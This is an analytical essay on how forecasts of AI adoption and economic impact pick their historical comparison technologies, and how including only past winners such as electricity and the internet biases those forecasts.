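# Choosing reference classes for AI progress without selecting on past winners

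## What is a reference class, and how can success get selected into it?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with the current one. Someone planning a new kitchen can ask how long other kitchens took, and someone predicting how a new technology will spread can look at how earlier ones did. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on such comparisons, usually with electricity, the internet or the mobile phone. People remember these technologies because they succeeded. A forecaster who compares AI only with them may have assumed, before looking at any evidence, that AI will succeed too.

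*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI will add to incomes over ten years in the countries of the OECD (mostly rich economies) and the G20. The answer depends on how many firms will adopt AI, which nobody can observe yet, so the paper uses the adoption rates of earlier technologies. In its central scenario, AI spreads through business about as fast as computers and the internet did. In a slower scenario it spreads like electricity, and in a faster one like mobile phones. Ten years after each technology became easy to use, electricity had reached 23% of American firms, and computers and the internet had reached 40%. Mobile phones had reached 60%, though that figure counts individuals because data on firms were lacking. At these rates, about 30% to 60% of firms in leading countries such as the United States, Ireland and Korea would use AI in their core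 business by 2034. The income gains are about 50% larger than in the central scenario if AI spreads like mobile phones, and about 40% smaller if it spreads like electricity.

This forecast rests on a very small set of cases, which Filippucci and colleagues describe as the previous major general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that most of the economy uses, that keep improving and that prompt further inventions. All the ones they name ended up nearly everywhere. The projection assumes much the same for AI. Every scenario climbs toward a long-run ceiling of 80% of firms, and the scenarios differ only in how fast they climb. AI doesn't stall at, say, a tenth of firms in any of them, and the economists could hardly have drawn such a scenario from a handful of technologies that never stalled. They do say that their results are conditional on assumptions about AI, though readers who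 see only the headline range will miss this, and they mention in a footnote that many firms have so far failed to get beyond pilot projects.

### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasting from similar cases is older than its current name. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information. A publisher's knowledge of a new novel's author, style and plot is "singular" information, while knowledge of how novels sell in general is "distributional" information, or base-rate data. A base rate here means the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome, such as the proportion of novels that sold more than 15,000 copies.

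Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on the details of a case and neglect statistics about similar cases, even when the details are scanty and the statistics are good. They called working from the details an "internal approach" and working from the record of similar cases an "external approach", and later renamed these the inside view and the outside view. The inside view tends to produce optimistic plans because people are bad at adding up the chances of separate mishaps. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. The record of past buildings already includes the effects of strikes and storms, so a forecaster who uses it doesn't have to imagine each mishap.

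The best-known illustration is a story Kahneman tells in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would take. The answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development, about other teams at the same stage. Fox replied that about 40% of them had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Minutes earlier, Fox had given an estimate in line with everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

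Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke and warns against treating it as evidence for the outside view. His argument for the outside view is a general one, and it requires the forecaster to choose the reference class properly, which is most of the difficulty.

An inclusion rule is the test that decides which cases get into a reference class. It has to specify what counts as a case. The internet was a great success, but eToys, a company that sold toys over it, was worth $7.7 billion on the stock market in February 2000 and closed in March 2001. A forecaster will record a success if the cases are technologies, but a failure if they are the businesses built on them. The rule also has to specify which resemblances matter. Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), in a passage reproduced in the online textbook chapter *The outside view*, imagine a manager who wants to build a plant for olefins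 (a family of basic industrial chemicals) with a new processing technology. The better class may be chemical plants of any kind that used a new process when they were built, rather than the olefin plants now in operation that the manager will think of first, because the newness of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does.

There are usually several plausible classes. For the novel, the publisher could use books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general, and each would give a different base rate. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) says the class must be broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough for a fair comparison, and concedes that such a class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Philosophers call the general difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem.

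AI is unusual, but it may still have a reference class if we forecast a quantity it shares with other technologies. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukemia, but they also pointed out that changing the quantity to be forecast can sometimes make cases comparable. The costs of developing a missile and a drug have little in common, but the percentage by which each project overran its budget may be comparable. Filippucci and colleagues take a similar approach. An AI model is not much like an electric motor, but both can be measured by the share of firms using them after ten years. AI's unusualness is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, at least for forecasts of adoption, though the choice of which technologies to include in the class is still a concern.

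### How the failures go missing

Suppose that Fox had known of ten textbook teams, of which six finished and four gave up, and that the education ministry kept a file on each. An analyst takes out only the six files of teams that finished and reports that teams of this kind always finish. This is selecting on the outcome, because the analyst chose the cases by the result that the class is meant to predict. Now suppose instead that the ministry threw away the file of every team that gave up. A second, careful analyst takes out every file that is left, finds six, and reports the same thing. This is survivorship bias, the error that arises when cases that failed or vanished are missing from the data.

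Both analysts arrive at a success rate of 100% when the true figure is 60%, but their errors need different repairs. The first analyst can go back to the drawer and apply a better inclusion rule. No rule will help the second analyst, because the missing teams are not in the drawer, and somebody will have to reconstruct them from another source, such as old budgets or Fox's memory. The errors can also occur together. The manager who looks only at olefin plants "now in operation" excludes every plant that has closed, and the industry directory may also have dropped those plants years ago.

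Selection on the outcome is more often built into a definition than done openly. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) describes these technologies as ones that are "widely used", and gives steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among its examples. That is a reasonable use of the term, but if wide use is a condition of membership, then 100% of general-purpose technologies came into wide use by definition, and a forecaster learns nothing about AI's chances from that number. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, note that transformative technologies of this type have often set off periods of faster growth. That is true, but a technology without such effects would probably not have been called "transformative".

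Other definitions are less exposed to the problem. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define general purpose technologies by their own characteristics, not by their effects on the wider economy, so a technology could in principle qualify and still disappoint. They accept that marginal cases will be uncertain, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

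The wording of a question can also select for success. Kahneman first asked Fox about teams that *had developed* a curriculum from scratch, and then how much longer they had needed to finish. Both questions, taken literally, cover only teams that finished, so a literal answer would have been "seven to ten years", with no mention of the 40% that never finished. Fox mentioned the failures because he thought back to all the teams that had once been at the same stage as Kahneman's, and noticed that some had never finished. He said he had not realized this before, although he had known the facts all along.

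A second defect of a class without failures is that it can't show whether a trait common among winners sets them apart from losers. The business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate this with racehorses in *Bubbles and Crashes*. Suppose a breeder studies the diets of every Triple Crown winner and finds that most ate more oats and grains than vegetables. The horses that came last may have eaten the same diet, and the breeder can't know without checking. To study what causes speculative bubbles, Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore gathered fifty-eight major innovations, whether or not a bubble had followed.

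Arguments from resemblance have the same problem. People often say that AI will succeed because it resembles electricity, for example in having uses in many industries and getting cheaper every year. Those traits are evidence that AI will succeed only if technologies that failed were less likely to have them. Perhaps they were, but a list of electricity, the internet and the mobile phone can't be used to check, because it contains no failed technologies.

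Vivid success stories, such as the internet's, make matters worse because they tend to crowd out statistics, even when people have the statistics in front of them. *The outside view* summarizes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004) in which participants chose treatments for a fictitious disease after learning how often each treatment worked and reading about one patient. When a treatment worked 30% of the time, 7% of participants chose it if the patient's story was bad, and 78% if it was good.

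### Whether, how long and how much

A forecast about a technology may predict whether it will succeed, how long success will take, or how large its effects will be if it succeeds. People often confuse these questions, and Kahneman's textbook project shows why they should keep them separate. Fox's figures implied about a 60% chance of finishing, and a duration of seven to ten years for a team that finished. They didn't cover the effects of a finished textbook, because nobody had asked about those. The ministry lost its enthusiasm during the eight years of work, and no school ever used the book.

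A reference class can be sound for one of these forecasts and useless for another. The class of finished textbooks is the right one for estimating how long a successful project lasts, since a team that gave up has no completion time, but it can't show whether a project will succeed. People can easily confuse the two questions. Someone who hears "Teams like ours take seven to ten years" may expect a book within a decade, when the chance of one was only about 60%. Kahneman and Tversky describe a similar mistake among experts who estimate a firm's future revenue while silently assuming that there will be no war or depression. Their range seems to cover all the uncertainty but covers only what remains under that assumption. Forecasting from a winners-only class, one whose members all succeeded, likewise assumes success without anyone stating it.

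By this standard, Filippucci and colleagues' approach is better than their list of technologies might suggest. They use the historical class to estimate the pace of adoption, where a class of successes is easiest to defend. They derive the size of the effect from experiments in which AI tools raised performance by about 30% on average and from estimates of how many tasks AI can speed up.

Even for pace, though, a class of successes is safe only if its members were not chosen for being quick. The technologies that first come to mind may well be those that spread within living memory and surprised people. The starting date also needs care, because Filippucci and colleagues count ten years from each technology's "user-friendly breakthrough", which is much easier to identify afterwards. If a technology spent thirty years as an expensive curiosity before its breakthrough, the count would omit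 those years. That does no harm if AI has already had its breakthrough, but the ten-year figures would be badly misleading for a technology still waiting for one.

Whether AI has already succeeded depends on what one means by success. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. If success means widespread use by people, a base rate from failed inventions adds little. Yet Filippucci and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of firms in OECD countries used AI intensively in their core business in 2024. Business use then grew by about half in a year in both the European Union and the United States, but from such a low base that its eventual level is still very uncertain. To predict that level, a forecaster needs to know how often technologies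 with a promising start in business went on to reach most firms, so the reference class must include those that did not.

Selection can also bias forecasts of how large a technology's effects will be. A class made up only of widely used technologies may still be a fair guide to the effects of wide use, provided it includes those that changed little. If the inclusion rule also requires a large effect on the economy, as the word "transformative" does, those cases drop out, and the average effect in the class will be too high even as a forecast for technologies that become widely used.

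## Which technologies is AI compared with, and how were they chosen?

Writers who compare AI with an earlier technology, such as the printing press or electricity, seldom say why they chose it. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object that such analogies rarely specify which property the technologies are supposed to share. Someone who calls AI a new printing press may mean that it will spread knowledge more widely, weaken established authorities or change culture quickly, and each meaning would give a different lesson from history. The paper is about regulation, but forecasts have the same weakness. If a writer gives no rule for choosing comparisons, readers have to infer one from the technologies included.

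*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on whether AI will displace the keyboard, sorts its precedents by what they can predict. The shift from speech to writing took millennia and the shift from manuscripts to print took about a century, so the paper uses them as evidence of how much AI could change, but not how fast. Most historical comparisons are less careful and use one short list of precedents to predict both.

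### Electricity and the case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They propose treating AI as people have treated other powerful technologies, rather than as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term includes technologies with large effects. They present their view of AI as the median outcome and don't assign probabilities to it.

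Their argument for delay is that reorganizing work around an invention takes time. Electrification is the standard example. Factories once ran on steam from a large central plant, and in the account O'Reilly published, early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, write that firms had to redesign their layouts, transmission systems and production processes around the electric motor. AI should take time for similar reasons. Users have to learn what it is good for, and then organizations, and sometimes laws, have to adapt.

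The implied inclusion rule is "powerful general-purpose technologies". Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting how long change will take, and they do not doubt that AI will catch on. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says outright that AI is not going away and will not become a niche like crypto. A list of successes can be used to forecast pace, but this one has only two cases, electricity and the internet, and they differ a good deal. In Filippucci and colleagues' data, the internet spread through American firms much faster than electricity did.

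Electricity therefore works better as an illustration of the mechanism than as a base rate for delay. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this, because the guide describes their causal account as the core of the thesis. Testing that account would require finding general-purpose technologies that needed little reorganization and checking whether their effects came sooner. A list of technologies remembered for their long delays can't be used for this.

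In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects to the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies", because impacts may be gradual only at first. The objection is fair about the history, since the record of electric motors doesn't rule out a technology that starts slowly and then speeds up. It is less damaging to the argument that institutions could hold AI back however capable it became. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

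### General-purpose technologies and late gains

Economists usually work from a longer list. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, gives a typical one: the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. The greatest benefits of electricity came from its use in nearly every other industry, and Zeytoon-Nejad concludes that AI can follow a similar path. Elsewhere in the essay, Zeytoon-Nejad makes a stronger claim, that the question is "not whether AI will transform the economy" but how. This may well be right, but the list can't support it because it includes only technologies that transformed the economy.

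The same technologies are also the basis for expecting a delay before AI affects the economy. According to an IMF article (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam had a slower and smaller effect than people once believed, with gains only after 1830. Steam-powered sectors were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its growth much, and workers had to move into factories. Later, firms had to rebuild production lines to use electricity and reorganize their administration to use computers. DeLong concludes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that "history's most transformative inventions" rarely deliver on schedule.

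DeLong's phrase selects technologies by their outcome, as the word "transformative" usually does, so an investor can't use the record of these inventions to estimate how often a technology with delayed gains eventually delivers them. Such a list also makes the argument about lags very hard to refute, because a jump in productivity soon would be taken to show that AI is a general-purpose technology, while the lack of one would be taken to show that AI is still at the stage steam was at before 1830.

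In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI reduces the paid hours needed to make existing products, while new products create work later. If a 50% gain in AI's efficiency spreads over seven years, hired hours fall by only 0.23% at the worst point and recover after about seven years. American job data through the first quarter of 2026 show no clear difference between industries that are more and less exposed to language models. Esposito and Zhang point out that this fits their model, but would also fit if AI had no effect on payrolls. They think the hiring of newcomers into exposed occupations will distinguish between the two explanations sooner than industry totals.

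Comparing AI with electricity also leaves the size of the expected effect vague. The light bulb made output per hour grow faster while it spread, and then growth slowed again. The dynamo kept leading to new products and new ways to organize a business, so its effect on growth may have lasted much longer. A forecaster who says that AI resembles electricity should say which of the two they mean.

### Adoption charts and their starting dates

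Adoption charts give the opposite impression from the lag argument. They plot the share of people using each technology by years since launch, and AI usually comes out ahead. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes one of the most careful comparisons. It draws on a survey of more than 10,000 Americans, with questions modeled on those the government had once asked about computers. Two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of working-age adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years and 20% for the internet after two. AI's lead was small at work, where 27% of workers used generative AI after two years and 25% used computers after three.

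The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, raises its estimate for late 2024 to 45% and describes adoption at work as "faster than" the PC's, where the working paper had said it was as fast. The latest figure in the economists' tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), is 61.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 in the second quarter of 2026. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) puts monthly use at 64% of American adults around the turn of the year.

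All such comparisons depend on the year the count begins. Bick and colleagues count computer adoption from the IBM PC in 1981, internet adoption from the opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI adoption from ChatGPT in 2022. They mention in a footnote that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977, and that starting there would make the PC's spread look slower. They chose the dates partly from ChatGPT's answers, which they print in an appendix. Statista's *Adoption rate of recent technologies in the United States* counts smartphone adoption from the iPhone in June 2007, tablet adoption from the iPad in April 2010, and generative AI adoption from ChatGPT.

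These starting points are all hit products. Bick and colleagues note that the IBM PC was the first computer to sell more than a million units, and people had been buying smartphones for years before the iPhone. Counting from the hit product omits the slow years before it, as in Filippucci and colleagues' count. A technology that never had a hit product has no starting date, so it can't appear on the chart.

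Esposito and Zhang date each technology from what they call the first usable product. They use 1977 for PCs, 1995 for the internet, and February 2019 for AI, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. By the second quarter of 2026, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. That took seven years counted from GPT-2, and the internet had reached a similar level (42%) at about the same age. Counted from ChatGPT, the same survey result took three and a half years, which means AI spread through work nearly twice as fast as the internet. The 2019 date seems unfairly early, since few people had any use for GPT-2, a research model, while anyone with enough money could buy an Apple II. But it is no more arbitrary than dating smartphones from the iPhone.

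The choice of what to count matters as much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) finds that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers reported using generative AI for work. The wording of a question can also change the result. According to Esposito and Zhang, 10% of firms told the Census Bureau in October 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. In November the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17%.

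Some comparisons set the slow part of one technology's spread against the whole of another's. Anthropic (2025), which makes the chatbot Claude, supports its claim of "unprecedented adoption speed" by noting that electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it. But farms were among the last places in America to get electricity, while the AI figure given alongside, 40%, is for all employees. Anthropic also says the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two, which is a fairer comparison.

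*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) has a table that ranks the PC as the slowest technology, followed by the internet, mobile phones, and then AI, which it calls the "fastest in history". All four are successes, so the ranking leaves out technologies that started quickly and then stalled, which are the cases a skeptic would most want to see.

#### A stated rule

*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, is unusual in stating its inclusion rule. It uses data on technologies in American homes and includes only those that reached 70% of households. Among these, the time needed to reach 70% fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. If the trends are extended to 2022, ChatGPT would take about ten and a half years to reach 30% and about 13 to reach 70%. In fact, 30% of Americans were using it weekly after about two and a half years. Epoch AI acknowledges in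 a footnote that the rule introduces selection bias, because some products, such as the waffle iron, never get into most homes, but says this doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

Leaving out technologies that spread slowly or stalled probably doesn't undermine the claim that AI has spread unusually fast. Their omission makes the historical benchmark faster, so including them would, if anything, increase AI's lead. The same reasoning doesn't support the 13-year figure, which assumes that ChatGPT will reach 70% at all.

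The falling trend is also less certain than it looks, because the data end in 2005. A technology launched in 1905 had a century to reach the 70% of homes required for inclusion in the sample, but one launched in 1985 had only twenty years. Slow recent technologies are therefore missing, which makes adoption in recent decades look faster than it was. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that the data end before the outcome of a case is known. Even the internet was excluded because it had not reached 70% in the data.

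#### A hundred million users in two months

Another widely circulated chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far ahead of Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix. The guide criticizes this choice of comparisons because a social network is of little use until a user's friends join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix started with a limited catalog and charged a subscription. The chart also omits Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, although the guide says Threads turned out to be "something of a dud".

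Adding Threads would weaken the inference from a fast start to lasting success, though it would not make ChatGPT's growth slower. The guide also says that ChatGPT only doubled its users over the following year. But ChatGPT kept growing, and by December 2024 OpenAI was reporting more than 300 million weekly users, a figure Bick and colleagues cite.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor care about how long people use AI and what they use it for. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The charts mostly count anyone who has used AI at all, or at least once in a week or month. So people can use electricity and the internet to argue either that AI will be slow, by timing the reorganization of work, or that it is the fastest technology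 ever, by timing first use.

### Railways and the dot-com boom

Comparisons of AI spending with the railways and the dot-com boom usually allow for failure only by investors. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s and American internet shares after 2000. Many shareholders lost their money, but the trains kept running and the internet kept growing. By this reasoning, even an AI crash would leave something valuable behind. Esposito and Zhang cite estimates that US private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025. They warn that historical investment series measure different assets at different prices, so their growth rates can't be used to compare how fast technologies transform an economy.

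In *Three Years to Everywhere*, the newsletter writer scenarica says that the internet survived the dot-com crash, which wiped out $5 trillion in market value within two years. The essay says Amazon, Google and eBay survived because their products had become necessities. That may be true, but one would have to check whether the companies that closed had sold anything less necessary.

The railway analogy is used to forecast that AI will have lasting value, but it implicitly selects investment booms whose technology proved useful. To estimate how often a crash leaves something useful behind, a forecaster must also include booms in technologies that faded. Goldfarb and Kirsch's collection of innovations is one place to look for them. Even if the railway analogy holds perfectly, AI firms could fail as eToys did, and their shareholders could lose everything.

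### Lists of failures

Skeptics can make the same mistake by comparing AI only with failures. Technology companies promised that people would work and meet in the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, and that families would watch television in 3D. Neither happened on anything like the promised scale, so, the argument goes, AI will disappoint too. But this list excludes heavily promoted technologies that succeeded, such as the internet, so its failure rate is 100% by construction.

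Past disappointments in AI seem a better reference class, since they at least concern the same field. Funding and interest collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, periods known as AI winters. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models how the spread of an innovation through networks can cause chaotic booms and busts, which would make another winter possible even for a technology that people find useful. But it also cites a study of one American college or university where AI spread 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks predict.

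If the cases are waves of enthusiasm for AI, a list of AI winters is a selected sample because it includes only the waves that ended in one. A skeptic who counts only those waves leaves out the current one, which Esposito and Zhang date from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. The current wave has lasted fourteen years and produced ChatGPT. Judgments of the earlier waves also depend on when they are made. For example, an analyst in 1990 could reasonably have classed AI as a failure.

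A fairer rule would rely on something the forecaster already knows. For example, the class could consist of consumer technologies that most adults were using within four years of a mass-market launch. This would exclude the metaverse and 3D television because too few people adopted them, regardless of what happened to them later. It would include technologies that spread that fast and then faded. If the skeptic can find several of these, they are much better evidence than 3D television.

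### Panics about past technologies

Some people list past technologies to support a forecast that AI will be safe. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, treats the myth of Prometheus as an early panic about technology. He grants that fire can burn down cities but argues that people with such fears ignore the far greater benefits of "most – all? – new technologies". In a public debate on AI risk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave more examples: Socrates opposed writing, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and people once believed that passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometers an hour. LeCun also recommended an archive of newspaper clippings with mistaken predictions about technology.

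The objection is that such a list can include only technologies that proved safe. People who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, so nobody now cites them as an example of foolish panic. The same is true of those who warned about pesticides and food additives that turned out to be harmful. An archive of mistaken predictions can't show how accurate predictions have been in general. This is selection on the outcome more than survivorship bias, because records of the harmful technologies still exist and anyone could add them.

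The objection succeeds if Andreessen is claiming that warnings about AI are probably wrong, because he would need to know what share of all such warnings proved wrong, and the list doesn't show that. The words "most – all?" suggest he is making this stronger claim. If he means only that fear doesn't prove danger, the objection fails, since a few false alarms are enough to support that point and the list includes them.

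Adding the harmful technologies would help less than expected because their outcomes are hard to classify. Engines caught fire many times before engineers learned to build firewalls and fire-suppression systems into vehicles. An early warning about engine fires was correct, but someone who looks only at today's vehicles would count it as a false alarm. A better argument for Andreessen is that people usually make dangerous technologies safer by trial and error, as they did with engines. That argument would apply to AI only if people survived the early errors and could correct them, which those who fear extinction doubt.

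Warnings of human extinction are also subject to survivorship bias, which no amount of research can correct. The historical record cannot include a warning that came true, because nobody would have survived to record it. We would therefore find only false alarms whether past dangers had been small or large. None of this is evidence that AI is dangerous, and someone who listed airships and pesticides to prove that it is would be making Andreessen's mistake in reverse.

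### Rival views of technological history

Informed people choose such different cases partly because they disagree about how technology develops. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong form and a weak one. The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge held the strong transformationalist view, that radical change is inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds a weaker one, that it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that technical knowledge alone can't settle: whether intelligence needs a biological basis, how far ahead a forecast should look, and what path technology follows over the long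 term.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing rapidly and then leveling off. But he argues that new technologies take over from old ones, so the succession of S-curves adds up to exponential growth. A forecaster who compares AI with a single technology, such as electricity, will therefore expect a plateau, while one who compares it with the whole succession will not.

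Kurzweil's succession is open to the same objection as the shorter lists, because it joins technologies that had successors. No supersonic airliner has replaced Concorde since its last flight in 2003. A curve drawn only through progress that continued can't show how often progress stops. The method is also old. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

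The camps also disagree about how far ahead to look. The guide recounts exchanges with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence is imminent. The team kept asking Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and regarded the lack of an answer as a defect. The two replied that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. Electricity's slow start looks like the relevant precedent over a short horizon, while the extent of the changes it brought stands out over a century.

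Fisher and Severini conclude that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change rather than disagreements about the technologies themselves. They make a good case that Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom rely heavily on assumptions about history. But their reading can't establish how much the three would still disagree if they shared one view of history, and part of the dispute is about measurable facts. According to the guide, the camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. That disagreement may have less to do with philosophy than with whether they start measuring in 2019 or 2022.

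| Comparison | Inclusion rule, stated or implied | Outcome selected on |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: electricity, the internet | Powerful general-purpose technologies | Eventual wide use |
| Zeytoon-Nejad and DeLong: steam to computers | Inventions that transformed the economy | Large economic effect |
| Bick and colleagues: the PC, the internet | Technologies with a mass-market product to start the clock | Commercial success |
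| Epoch AI: household technologies | Reached 70% of US homes in data ending in 2005 | Wide use and, for recent cases, speed |
| Railways, the dot-com boom | Investment booms whose technology lasted | Lasting usefulness |
| The metaverse, 3D television | Heavily promoted technologies that flopped | Failure |
| AI winters | Waves of AI enthusiasm that ended in a collapse | Disappointment |
| Andreessen and LeCun: fire, printing, trains | Technologies that people feared and kept | Safety |
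| Kurzweil: a succession of S-curves | Technologies that had successors | Continued progress |

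## When is it a mistake to compare AI only with technologies that succeeded?

Comparing AI only with successes ruins some forecasts and does no harm to others. A little arithmetic helps to tell them apart. The expected effect of a technology is its average effect over all the ways things could turn out:

expected effect = (chance of success × average effect if it succeeds) + (chance of failure × average effect if it fails)

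A winners-only class can supply only one of these quantities, the average effect if the technology succeeds. The case against using such a class to forecast AI's effect can be written as an argument:

1. The forecaster wants AI's expected effect, not only its effect if things go well.
2. The expected effect depends on the chance of success and on what happens after a failure.
3. A winners-only class gives only the average effect of success.
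4. Technologies that fail have smaller effects, on average, than technologies that succeed.
5. AI may still fail.

A forecaster who uses the average effect of successful technologies as their forecast for AI will overestimate AI's expected effect. The overestimate equals AI's chance of failure multiplied by the difference between the average effect of technologies that succeeded and the average effect of those that failed.

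Forecasters can justify comparing AI only with successes by saying openly that their forecast assumes AI succeeds, as Filippucci and colleagues do when they call their results conditional. They can also argue that failure would not have a smaller effect, though whether that is true depends on what failed. A failure for investors can still be a success for the economy, as Britain's railways were. But if investors have paid for buildings and machines that nobody needs, failure can do worse than nothing, and a forecast based on successes is then even further too high. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI may still fail.

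### One hundred invented technologies

Suppose that 100 technologies once looked as promising as AI did at its start. Twenty of them succeed, and each adds one percentage point to economic growth. The other eighty add nothing. (The numbers are invented. Measured failure rates come in a later section.)

A forecaster who looks only at the winners predicts an extra 1.0 point of growth. Averaging over the full class gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points, so the winners-only forecast is five times what it should be. When failures add nothing, the winners-only forecast equals the full-class forecast divided by the chance of success. It is double what it should be when that chance is 50%, but only about 11% too high when the chance is 90%.

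Each of the hundred technologies adds either one point or nothing, so a forecaster who reports only the average of 0.2 points hides the most important fact about the class, which is that most of its members add nothing.

But we now know things about AI that we didn't know at its start. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a founder who says "My startup is going to be the next Google." The vast majority of startups end up nothing like Google, so the founder's chances look poor. The next step is to ask how this startup differs from others whose founders thought the same.

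Suppose, then, that AI has passed some test that all twenty winners passed, and that twenty of the eighty losers passed it too. Only the forty technologies that passed are still relevant. Half of them are winners, so AI's chance of success is 20/40 and the forecast rises to 0.5 points. How far it rises depends on how many losers passed:

| Losers that passed the test (of 80) | Chance of success | Forecast (points of growth) |
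|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 60 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

The best defense of comparing AI only with successful technologies, such as electricity and the internet, is that AI has already done things that failed technologies hardly ever do, so a forecaster may leave the failures out. This defense depends on how many failed technologies did the same things. If none did, the successful technologies are exactly the right comparison, but if all of them did, these achievements are no evidence that AI will succeed.

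### The tests AI has passed

The defense is sound in principle, so its strength depends on which tests AI has passed and how many failures passed them too.

AI's popularity is strong evidence that people will keep using it, but much weaker evidence that it will raise economic growth. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT with Facebook, which took eight and a half years, and with Instagram, TikTok and Twitter. All of these succeeded as products, but they may well count as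 failures when judged by their contribution to growth. Social networks and smartphones spread to billions of people during the business cycle that ran from late 2007 to late 2019, when American output per hour grew by only 1.5% a year, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth might have been even lower without them, but the period shows that technologies can gain billions of users while productivity grows slowly.

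Revenue is a harder test because customers have to pay. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, but *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that both OpenAI and Anthropic were growing much faster than that. It put their combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

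AI passes the test under either method of counting revenue, but adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures together probably mixes the two methods. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that when a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue in October was therefore $50 billion by its own method, not the $70 billion that news outlets had reported.

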